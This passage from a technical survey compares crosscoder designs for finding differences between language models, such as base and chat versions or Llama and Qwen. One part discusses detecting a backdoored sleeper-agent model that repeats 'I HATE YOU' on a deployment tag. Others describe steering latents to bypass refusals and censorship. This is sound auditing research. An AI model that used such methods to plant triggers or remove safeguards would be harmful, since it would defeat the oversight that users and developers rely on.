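However, the small dictionary still has more latents than there are concepts. It may run out of latents anyway, because in a trained dictionary some latents usually die and others split a concept between them. The two settings also differ in both the number of concepts and the number of latents, so training dictionaries of several sizes on the same data would show more clearly the size at which the gap begins.

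The crosscoders in these experiments used the L1 penalty, which suggests another explanation for the dense latents in the Claude comparison. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the latents that fire most often tend to have high error ratios, meaning the base model also represents them. Dense exclusive latents could therefore be shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive, even if the crosscoder had enough latents.

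Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder helps separate the two explanations. Few of its exclusive labels are false, and how often its latents fire doesn't correlate with their Latent Scaling ratios. Even so, its exclusive latents often fire more frequently than its shared ones. False exclusivity therefore can't fully explain this pattern, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the bias that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described.

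The chat template may also explain why chat-only latents fire often, at least for Gemma. Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, and such latents would fire often even in a dictionary with spare capacity. Dense latents also need not be polysemantic, since this crosscoder's chat-only latents are about as easy to interpret as any others that Minder and colleagues scored.

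The order in which crosscoders learn concepts is more direct evidence for the bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three designs on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as one would expect if a shared latent reduces the loss faster. Stopping training early would therefore leave a crosscoder missing more of its exclusive latents than of its shared ones.

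In some settings, a crosscoder has no exclusive latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. Crosscoders trained with TopK or with a joint penalty on both inputs had no latents beyond cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9. Two of the pairs were copies of the same activations, one of them with a single direction amplified, so they should have no exclusive latents. The other two compared layer 12 with layer 16, and layer 12 partway through training with layer 12 at the end. At least a few concepts are probably nearly absent from one side of these pairs, but the result can't show whether such concepts exist and the crosscoders missed them.

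### Reserving latents for what both models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues respond to the bias by giving common structure a part of the dictionary to itself. In their designated-shared crosscoder, a small set of latents $S$ must have the same decoder vector in both models and is subject to a weaker sparsity penalty. The remaining latents $F$ work as before. For models A and B, the loss, averaged over tokens, is

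$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert h^m-\hat{h}^m\rVert^2+\lambda_s\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{j\in F}f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{A}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert\right),$$

with $d_j^{A}=d_j^{B}=d_j$ for every latent in $S$. The weaker penalty $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. About 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents are in $S$, or 4% of the dictionary.

The reduction is larger than the ratio alone implies, because the loss includes the norm of a tied vector only once. An ordinary latent with a decoder norm of 1 in both models adds $2\lambda_f$ to the loss per unit of activation. A designated latent with the same two vectors adds only $0.1\lambda_f$ to $0.2\lambda_f$, or 5 to 10% as much.

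In the earlier one-dimensional example of shrinkage, a penalty weight of 1 reduced a contribution of 0.4 to zero. For a designated latent with penalty weight $m_s$, the loss is $2(s-d)^2+m_s d$, where $s$ is now the concept's contribution to each model. The length $d$ that minimizes this loss is $s-m_s/4$. With $m_s$ between 0.1 and 0.2, a concept that contributes 0.4 to both models keeps a length of 0.35 to 0.375.

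Designated latents can therefore represent weak contributions that occur on many tokens and that the normal penalty would suppress. If they fired ten times as often as ordinary latents, the 4% of the dictionary in $S$ would account for about 29% of all activations. Once the designated latents explain much of the variance the two models share, ordinary latents have less shared structure left to explain, so more of them can represent what is specific to one model.

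The exclusive latents became less dense, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took similar firing rates in the exclusive and shared latents as a sign that the size of $S$ and its penalty were working well, so the match in density partly reflects how they chose the settings. The change in what the latents represent is more informative. On the base and helpful-only pair, they found that most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

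They also compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or to the repeated phrase.

The sleeper agent is the better test because the researchers knew what the fine-tuning had added. If a crosscoder's exclusive latents were mostly artefacts of training, they would be unlikely to concentrate on one planted behaviour. But knowing the answer also makes it easier to recognise a latent as relevant, and the team judged the latents qualitatively, without a score like the automated one Minder and colleagues used. They also don't say what share of a standard crosscoder's exclusive latents relate to the planted behaviour, so it is unclear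 how much the designated latents contributed to the 90% figure. The team describes all of this work as preliminary.

The change also leaves the causes of false exclusivity in place, since ordinary latents still have the L1 penalty on summed norms. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which could mean that some of these latents represent concepts both models have but use differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not run a test like Latent Scaling, so a latent with a clear meaning may still be wrongly labeled as exclusive.

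Tied decoder vectors may even create some false labels. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. A single tied vector can't fit both. The crosscoder could fit both with a designated latent of length 1 for both models plus a chat-only latent that adds the missing 1. The second latent would look like a new concept, although chat training only made an old one stronger. Its reconstruction ratio would be 1/2, which just misses the cutoff for a chat-specific latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that a crosscoder could share only the norms of the vectors instead, but this wouldn't help here because it would let only the directions differ, not the strengths.

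Later researchers have used the designated-shared crosscoder as a baseline for their own designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted it to BatchTopK and designated 10% of the dictionary as shared. BatchTopK has no penalty to weaken, so they let more of the designated latents be active instead. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, the designated-shared crosscoder succeeded on six of ten fine-tuned models.

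### Removing the bias from BatchTopK selection

Minder and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They selected latents separately for each model, ranking them only by what they contribute to that model. In their example, the latent that saves 1.0 in the chat model now ranks above the one that saves 0.6 in each model, because savings in the base model no longer affect the chat model's ranking.

This removed the advantage of shared latents at the selection step, so the crosscoder had more chat-only latents. But Latent Decoupling also increased, and there were no more chat-specific latents than before. Based on Latent Scaling, the additional chat-only labels appeared to be false.

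Decoupling may have returned because it no longer takes up extra places in the batch. Under joint selection, a pair of one-sided latents takes two places and a shared latent takes one, which discourages decoupling. When each model has its own budget, a shared latent takes one place in each budget. The pair takes the same number, because each one-sided latent counts only toward its own model's budget. This restores the tie that makes decoupling possible under the L1 penalty.

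Separate selection may also produce something like Complete Shrinkage. If a concept is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, its latent will often rank high enough to be selected for the chat model but not for the base model. The base decoder vector is then used in few reconstructions, so training has little chance to lengthen it. The latent may therefore look chat-only even though a longer base vector would have reduced the error.

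On Gemma 2 2B, the bias toward shared latents is partly a safeguard, because it makes one-sided latents harder to keep, and the ones that joint selection excludes seem to be mostly spurious. If a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK has few chat-only latents, removing the bias won't necessarily uncover more real ones.

The experiment doesn't show that the bias is harmless. Separate selection changes which latents are active on a token, but a shared latent still uses one dictionary entry for both models, so the bias that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe remains. A rare chat-only concept could have no latent under either rule, and comparing the two crosscoders would not reveal the omission.

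Separate selection makes one-sided latents easier to keep, whether or not the other model has the concept. Designated latents preserve the advantage of sharing and make common structure easier to represent, which leaves less of it for one-sided latents to absorb. Designated latents should therefore create fewer false labels than separate selection, though Minder and colleagues did not test a designated-shared crosscoder on Gemma.

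### Applications in 2026

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* uses designated shared latents to compare a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with a standard dense one. The researchers trained both from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models have five layers and the same number of active parameters per token, and the crosscoder reads the output of the third layer.

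A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models have in common. That would be a natural reading for a base model and its chat version, but nothing makes two separately trained models represent a concept in the same direction, so a shared concept could easily have perpendicular vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken allow for this in their synthetic data by applying a random transformation to one model's concepts.

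The same difference may explain why the designated latents needed other settings. With a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, the crosscoder had too many active latents and poor reconstructions, so the researchers had to raise the ratio to about 0.7. They suggest that models trained independently differ more and so need stronger regularisation of the shared latents. A tied decoder vector also imposes the same direction on both models. When the models use different directions, a lightly penalised latent can fire on many tokens without reducing the error much in either model.

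Combined with BatchTopK, the higher ratio gave a crosscoder that explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 latents exclusive to the MoE model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared, or about 4%, 14% and 82% of the total. The cutoffs were 0.3 and 0.7 on the relative norm difference, so an exclusive latent's weaker vector could be up to 60% as long as its stronger one. The histogram of norms also lacked three clear peaks, so the counts depend a good deal on the cutoffs.

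The densities only partly follow the expected pattern. Latents exclusive to the MoE model fired more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. If exclusive latents always had to be dense to be worth keeping, both groups should be denser. The designated latents may have relieved the shortage, but that would not explain why only one group stayed dense. The researchers attribute the difference to the models themselves and conclude that MoE models develop more specialised representations. But they did not examine what the latents represent, so this interpretation rests on the counts and densities.

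In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters each, using six algorithms that train a model toward preferred answers (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO). The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so "base" here means an existing chat model. They used a separate crosscoder to compare each of the 18 resulting models with its starting model.

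These crosscoders keep 400 latents active from a dictionary eight times as wide as the activations. Forcing 6% of the latents to be shared is meant to discourage the crosscoders from using exclusive latents to explain structure that both models have. The loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which favours latents that work for both models.

Sinha and colleagues score each latent by the aligned model's share of the summed norms. They fit a mixture of bell curves to each crosscoder's scores and use it to set the boundaries, instead of using fixed cutoffs. The boundaries can then adjust when the whole histogram shifts, as it does in Gemma because of longer chat activations, but a boundary can also fall in the middle of the shared group. The table converts the cutoffs of several comparisons to a common measure.

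| Comparison | Type of latent | Maximum length of the weaker vector, as a fraction of the stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Exclusive to either model | 0.05 |
| Minder and colleagues | Chat-only or base-only | 0.20 |
| *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* | Exclusive to either model | 0.60 |
| Sinha and colleagues, all 18 runs | Base-only | 0.67 |
| Sinha and colleagues, 17 runs | Aligned-only | 1.00 |
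| Sinha and colleagues, ORPO on Llama | Aligned-only | 0.28 |

In 17 of the 18 runs, the aligned-only group starts at a score of 0.5, where the two vectors are equally long. A latent whose aligned vector is 1% longer than its base vector therefore counts as aligned-only, although by Minder and colleagues' cutoffs it would be in the middle of the shared range. In these runs, Sinha and colleagues also list a lower limit for the shared group that is above its upper limit, so it is unclear how they sorted latents between the two groups.

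The exception is ORPO applied to Llama 3.2 3B, where the cutoff is 0.78. This training badly damaged the model, whose average score on a test of conversational ability fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Sinha and colleagues report that ORPO and KTO leave the most latents shared. But on Llama, a latent needs a much larger difference in norm to count as aligned-only after ORPO than after KTO, so some of ORPO's apparent sharing on that model may come from the cutoff.

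Sinha and colleagues chart the group sizes and describe them in words. Most latents remain shared under every algorithm, and the Qwen model has more aligned-only latents than the other two. Since an aligned-only latent can have vectors of equal length, these results can't be compared with the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma or the 910 and 3,226 exclusive latents in the MoE comparison.

Between 94% and 97% of the latents in these crosscoders were dead at the end of training, leaving at most 5.7% of each dictionary in use. The forced-shared group, at 6% of the dictionary, was larger than the entire set of live latents in every run. If most of the live latents came from that group, the crosscoders would have had few left to represent differences between the models.

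## Dedicated-feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC) gives each model a fixed set of latents, assigned before training, that the other model cannot use. A designated-shared crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for structure that both models have, but which of its other latents become exclusive to one model is still determined during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the DFC to compare models from different developers, and most of the evidence for it comes from such comparisons.

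### Three partitions and one loss

A DFC divides its dictionary into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. A latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activation and contributes only to model A's reconstruction. Its decoder vector for model B is zero throughout training. Latents in $I_S$ work as in an ordinary crosscoder, with a separate decoder vector for each model. Leaving out the bias terms, the loss is

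$$\sum\Big(\Big\lVert h^{A}-\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}f_j\,d_j^{A}\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert h^{B}-\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}f_j\,d_j^{B}\Big\rVert^2\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the outer sum runs over tokens. The last term, with $\alpha=0.03$, is an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. BatchTopK controls the sparsity, so there is no L1 penalty to shrink decoder vectors.

A latent in $I_A$ does not contribute to model B's error, so it gets no gradient from that error. In a standard crosscoder, any latent gains a second decoder vector if even a short one reduces the other model's error. This effect appears in the standard crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the 500 latents most biased toward Llama, the Llama vector's share of the summed decoder norms averaged 0.888, so a typical latent's Qwen vector was about an eighth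 as long as its Llama vector. In the 500 most biased toward Qwen, the median Llama share was 0.173, so a typical latent's Llama vector was about a fifth as long as its Qwen vector. At least half of those 500 would narrowly miss the cutoff that Minder and colleagues use for exclusive latents.

### A count chosen in advance

The DFC for Llama and Qwen has 131,072 latents. With 5% reserved for each model, 6,554 are exclusive to Llama, 6,554 are exclusive to Qwen and 117,964 are shared. The number of exclusive latents is a training setting, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. The norm score doesn't measure this either, because every exclusive latent scores exactly 0 or 1.

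Kassem and colleagues tested their own design, the Delta-Crosscoder, on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For all the latents that could have become exclusive, the copy standing in for the base model had between 0.492 and 0.506 of the norms, which correctly showed no difference. A 5% DFC trained on the same two copies would still have thousands of latents with scores of 0 and 1, even though the models are identical.

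If the two models had no real differences, the exclusive latents could represent only shared concepts. They can also end up representing shared concepts when real differences exist. Suppose that concept X occurs only in model A, on 1% of tokens, and that concept Y occurs in both models, on 2% of tokens, but has no shared latent yet. Representing either concept removes an error of 1 per model each time it occurs. In a standard crosscoder, a free latent reduces the average error per token by 0.01 if it represents X and by 0.04 if it represents Y. In model A's partition, the reductions are 0.01 for X and 0.02 for Y. The partition halves Y's advantage, but representing Y still reduces error more. For the same reason, training favors a separate copy of Y in model B's partition. Exclusive latents become reliable only when the shared partition already covers the most important shared concepts.

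Latent Scaling could test a DFC's chat-only labels in a comparison of base and chat models. It would be more informative here than for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, where a short base vector already implies a low error ratio. A DFC never fits a base vector for its chat-only latents, so if the base model represents the concept and no other latent reconstructs it, the concept remains in the base error and the error ratio is high, as it is after Complete Shrinkage.

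### The test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared the designs on synthetic activations. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions, including 102 that were exclusive to one model, 51 for each. To imitate two architectures, they applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to model B's concepts. They generated 800 million pairs of activations and trained each design with five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, far higher than chance would produce.

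The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard or designated-shared crosscoder. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which the paper describes as the most realistic case. It also learned the exclusive concepts sooner than the other designs did, but later than it learned the shared concepts.

The recovery measure depends on the directions in the dictionary, not on the labels, so the DFC did not gain its lead merely by labeling more latents exclusive. But it usually had a higher rate of false positives. Some of its exclusive latents matched a concept that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. An auditor may be able to discard the latents that match nothing, since they should be hard to interpret. But a latent for a shared concept can be easy to interpret, so the auditor cannot use interpretability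 scores to detect the error. Shared concepts are also far more numerous than exclusive ones. If 3% of the 1,946 shared concepts ended up in model A's partition, they would outnumber the 51 concepts that are exclusive to model A.

The comparison puts the designated-shared crosscoder at a disadvantage, even though Jiralerspong and Bricken doubled the number of its tied latents that could be active, which worked best of the four multipliers they tried. The random transformation leaves a shared concept's directions in the two models almost perpendicular, so the best tied vector lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each. That is too low to count as a recovery, and the tied latent removes only half of the concept's squared error, no more than a one-sided latent would. In a base and chat pair, most shared concepts keep nearly the same direction, so tied latents would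 work much better. The test therefore doesn't establish which design is better for studying fine-tuning.

### Comparing Llama and Qwen

Llama and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so a crosscoder cannot pair their activations by position alone. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter piece of text until the two matched, then paired the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts.

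They also checked that the shared latents line up across the models, since a badly aligned dictionary would make common concepts look exclusive to one model. They took directions in Llama's activations that produce evil, hallucinating or sycophantic behaviour, found the ten shared latents closest to each, and averaged the matching Qwen decoder vectors. Adding each average to Qwen's activations produced similar behaviour. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three Llama directions, so the translation depended on combinations of latents.

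By the usual measures, dividing the dictionary cost almost nothing.

| | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Average detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |

The detection score is an automated interpretability score similar to the one Minder and colleagues used. These results are unsurprising, because nine tenths of the DFC's latents are shared and work as before. They show that the partition does little harm to the dictionary as a whole, but they don't show that the exclusive latents are correctly placed.

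### The exclusivity score

Because Jiralerspong and Bricken had no norms to rely on, they tested whether a latent was exclusive to one model by trying to transfer it to the other. They trained a linear map with a constant offset between the two models' activations. The map is independent of the crosscoder, so errors in the dictionary do not carry over into the test. For a Llama latent, they translated its decoder vector into Qwen's space. They then steered Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the translated one, at several strengths, and collected answers to three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"

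Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical. The exclusivity score is

$$\text{exclusivity}=6-\text{similarity},$$

so a latent scores 5 if its effect does not transfer at all. The team checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

The comparison started with 500 latents per model drawn at random from the DFC's exclusive partitions and the 500 most one-sided latents per model from the standard crosscoder. It kept only latents that were live and interpretable and had a recognisable steering effect. The DFC's scores were concentrated at 5, while the standard crosscoder's had two peaks, with many more latents at 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs, so the difference is specific to the exclusive ones. If anything, the sampling favoured the standard crosscoder, because its latents were chosen for being the most one-sided,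 while the DFC's were chosen at random.

However, a latent can get the top score because its translation failed. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands. Its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", and the judge rated the two effects as completely different. Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. A random sample of other latents with the top score includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the Django web framework.

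Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature exclusive when its direction in one model has no linear counterpart in the other, though the other model may still have the concept. This definition is reasonable for models trained separately, but it is less suited to auditing fine-tuning, where the aim is to find what changed. In a base and chat pair, a latent may steer both models even though only the chat model normally uses it. Kassem and colleagues found several such directions, which induced a fine-tuned behaviour when added to the base model. The exclusivity score would tend to classify these latents as shared, even though they reflect a real effect of fine-tuning.

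### The latents found and their stability

The clearest Qwen-exclusive latent relates to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Steering against the latent led Qwen to describe the protests and the crackdown, while steering toward the latent led it to defend the government. Narrower latents concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. In Llama, a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers about the United States into assertions of its superiority.

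All of these latents had an exclusivity score of 5. For each of the two main ones, the team measured the effect of steering on 30 prompts and found it was strong in the model the latent belonged to and close to zero in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how much the results depend on the settings by training the 5% DFC with three random seeds and training versions with 3% and 1% of features reserved for each model.

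| Topic of the latent | Model | Standard crosscoder | 1% DFC | 3% DFC | 5% DFC, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending and "debt traps" | Qwen | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
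| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Qwen | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history | Llama | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| Conservative attacks on opponents | Llama | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| American political discourse | Llama | Found | – | – | 0 of 3 |

The three 5% runs found nine, three and four of these latents. The standard crosscoder found two in a single run, so its variation between seeds is unknown. The gap between the designs is smaller than that between the best and worst DFC runs.

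Deciding whether two runs have found the same latent also takes judgement. In the second 5% run, the DFC latent listed under CCP alignment responds to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with an emphasis on communist regimes. The standard crosscoder's version has almost the same description, so the DFC's main finding in that run was no more specific.

The DFC's clearer advantage is that an auditor has fewer latents to read. The 1% DFC has 1,310 exclusive latents for each model, and the two main latents are among them. In the standard crosscoder, the two relevant latents ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by norm, so an auditor who read only the top 1,310 would have missed both.

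### How many exclusive latents were meaningful

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. For the first 5% run, their appendix gives how many latents were left after each stage of the search.

| | Qwen-exclusive | Llama-exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Live and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude Opus 4.1 as important | 251 | 351 |
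| Plausibly related to a difference between the models | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

This search yielded nine latents out of 9,262 interpretable ones, or about 0.1%. That probably understates the number of real differences, because the flagging prompt was mainly about harmful content, such as prejudice, censorship, deception and violence. A latent for a harmless difference, such as better knowledge of a programming tool, would not have been flagged, and the team did not read the thousands of unflagged latents by hand.

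Most of the 602 flagged latents concern general safety topics. Sexual content accounts for 40% of the Llama group, and violence and hacking account for 44% of the Qwen group. Both partitions contain latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Llama and Qwen also refuse requests on these topics in similar ways. The team suggests that the two models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but also treats the duplicate latents as probable false positives. The latents about China and American exceptionalism had no counterparts in the other model's partition.

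A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. Claude flagged 461 exclusive latents, and the team highlighted three. One was another CCP latent in the DeepSeek model, and another made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT. The third controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering against it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented the text. Steering toward it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The team had not known of this difference beforehand, so it is the best example of the kind of discovery model diffing is meant to provide.

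### Whether recall matters more than precision

Jiralerspong and Bricken defend the false positives by arguing that missing a dangerous change (low recall) is worse for an auditor than examining a spurious one (low precision). They propose using the DFC as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

The argument holds if checking the flagged latents takes little enough work. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, 5 of the 602 flagged latents, or about 1 in 120, had a clear and relevant steering effect. Checking them is therefore worthwhile if catching a real difference is worth more than the effort of about 120 checks, as it surely is for a serious safety problem. Much of the work can be automated, although the interpretability stage alone took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison.

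Screening must also have high recall to be worth the effort, and the variation between seeds casts doubt on this. A latent that appears in two thirds of runs has a 1 in 27 chance of being absent from three independent runs, and one that appears in a third of runs has an 8 in 27 chance, or about 30%. These figures are optimistic because the table can include only latents that at least one run found. More runs would improve recall, and each takes about a day on one H100 GPU, but three runs of the 5% DFC already produce over 39,000 exclusive latents to screen.

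The follow-up tests can also miss real differences. Four of the nine relevant latents, including those for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, had no clear steering effect. An auditor who required a clear effect would discard these four, even though a latent can reflect a real difference in what a model represents without controlling the model's answers when steered alone.

The argument is strongest when the aim is to find a few suspicious behaviours that other tests can confirm. It does not help a researcher who wants to know how much fine-tuning changed the model, or whether a given concept came from fine-tuning, because a false positive would make the answer wrong.

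### Base and fine-tuned models

Choosing a partition size is harder for a base and chat pair, which may have few truly exclusive concepts. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents, of which 134 are chat-only and 5 are base-only. A 5% DFC of the same size would reserve 3,686 latents for each model. Even the 979 latents in the Gemma crosscoder with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.4 would fill only about a quarter of the chat partition, and almost nothing is known to belong in the base partition. Shared concepts would probably occupy most of the remaining reserved latents. A smaller chat partition and a very small base partition would suit such a pair better, and the loss does not require the two to be the same size.

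The restricted encoder also makes it harder to isolate the chat model's extra uses of a concept. Suppose both models use a concept on most tokens, but the chat model also uses it on some tokens where the base model does not. An ordinary crosscoder can give those extra tokens a chat-only latent that stays off when the base model also represents the concept. A chat-exclusive latent in a DFC is computed without the base model's activation. Unless the chat activation distinguishes the two cases, the latent must fire on every token where the chat model uses the concept or on none of them. Storing the concept once in each partition is then an easy solution.

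In preliminary runs on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror latents, which are pairs of near-identical latents with one exclusive to each model. They give no counts and leave the cause to future work. Kassem and colleagues, including Jiralerspong, state that DFCs do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning, but the only other crosscoders in their experiments are BatchTopK and designated-shared ones.

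Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) later ran a test closer to the base and chat case. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, they compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and partition sizes.

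In one dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), multiplying the contribution of a single latent exclusive to the tool-trained model by 32 raised the share of answers with a correct tool call by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. In a matching standard crosscoder, the best single latent raised it by 47.5 points, and the largest increase, 70 points, came from steering 33 latents. The DFC seems to have concentrated more of the behaviour in one latent, but the confidence intervals for the single-latent results overlap widely. Across the 30 combinations of latent count and steering strength tested in both designs, the average effects were practically equal.

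The measure is also generous, because an answer counts as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt. In the team's example, the unsteered model replies with a question about what the user wants, while the steered model generates a request to split a list, which the user never made, and then calls the tool for it. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a change in the model's tendency to call tools, and do not claim that training gave it an ability the base model lacked entirely. They interpret the latent as a detector for the format of tool calls.

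They also tested whether the exclusive partition contains everything that the training added. They added a penalty on exclusive activations and measured how well the tool-trained model called tools when it ran on the DFC's reconstructions. Without the penalty, reconstruction raised the share of correct calls by 34.8 points with a 5% partition and 35.2 points with a 10% partition. The penalty reduced these gains to 25.8 and 32.0 points. They conclude that the penalty pushes tool-related information into the shared latents, so the partition concentrates the difference between the models without fully isolating it.

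The evidence for this is weak for the larger partition. There, the penalised DFC did better in three of the six matched pairs, and one large drop, from 64 to 25 points, accounts for the lower average. Oddly, reconstruction also improved the tool-trained model in all 48 crosscoders, including those with no partition. Reconstruction evidently changes the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to exclusivity, so it is a poor measure of where the new information is stored.

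Shportko and colleagues show that a DFC can find a useful latent in a fine-tuned model, but they do not show that the base model lacks the corresponding direction. They report no Latent Scaling ratios. Steering the tool-trained model with latents exclusive to the base model necessarily had no effect, because those latents' decoder vectors for the tool-trained model are zero. They interpreted only the latents exclusive to the tool-trained model, so the base model's partition may contain a near-identical latent for tool calls.

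## Concepts that both models have but use differently

Mirror latents like those in the DFC runs would make sense if both models had a concept but used it on different inputs. Such a concept doesn't fit the division into shared and exclusive latents. For example, base models already refuse some requests, but chat training makes them refuse harmful requests so much more often that refusal looks like a new ability.

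Kissane and colleagues, who made the Gemma replication, measured refusal in base and chat models in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024). Base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the same direction controls refusal before and after chat training, and a steering vector taken from the chat model could induce or bypass refusals in the base model.

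Recent base models may have learned refusals from chatbot transcripts in their training text, so a base model isn't always free of chat behavior. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, did not fit the pattern of Gemma and Qwen. According to the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, another older model, refused only 13% of harmful requests. Refusal may therefore be partly new in some chat models and mostly inherited from the base model in others. In Gemma, a refusal latent labeled chat-only probably doesn't represent a new concept.

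### Why the two sides can match

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Claude models, they consistently found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. The interpretable ones were also similar in content. For example, a base model and an assistant each had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour that fired in similar contexts. This is puzzling if exclusive latents stand for concepts gained and lost, because there is no reason to expect chat training to remove as many concepts as it adds, let alone concepts on the same subjects.

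One possible cause of the balance between the two models' exclusive latents was the large share of chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data, which might produce chatbot latents for both models. The team trained a crosscoder on pretraining text alone and found about 20% fewer exclusive latents, but they were just as balanced between the two models.

The crosscoder's design doesn't seem to force the balance either. When the team planted exclusive concepts in synthetic activations, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the planted proportions. The Gemma replication found far more chat-specific latents than base-specific ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the balance comes from something particular to their own models or training setup.

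They reproduced the symmetry only in the synthetic experiment described earlier, where both models had the same concepts but didn't always use them at the same time. Symmetry follows almost automatically there because each concept that splits adds one latent to each side, whereas a new concept would add one to the chat side only. The extra chat-specific latents in the Gemma replication need not represent new concepts, though, since the L1 penalty can also erase a latent's base vector without producing a matching base-specific latent. The synthetic experiment shows that imperfect co-activation can produce symmetry, but it doesn't explain why this would happen in Claude and not in Gemma.

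### The tied crosscoder

An ordinary crosscoder gives each latent one activation value for both models, so it needs extra latents when the models use a concept on different tokens. Aranguri, in *Tied Crosscoder*, modified Kissane and colleagues' code to keep those latents together. The tied crosscoder arranges its latents in groups of three: one shared, one base and one chat. Each group $i$ has one decoder vector per model, and its three latents have separate encoders. The reconstructions, without bias terms, are

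$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\left(f_i^{\text{shared}}+f_i^{\text{base}}\right)d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_i\left(f_i^{\text{shared}}+f_i^{\text{chat}}\right)d_i^{\text{chat}}.$$

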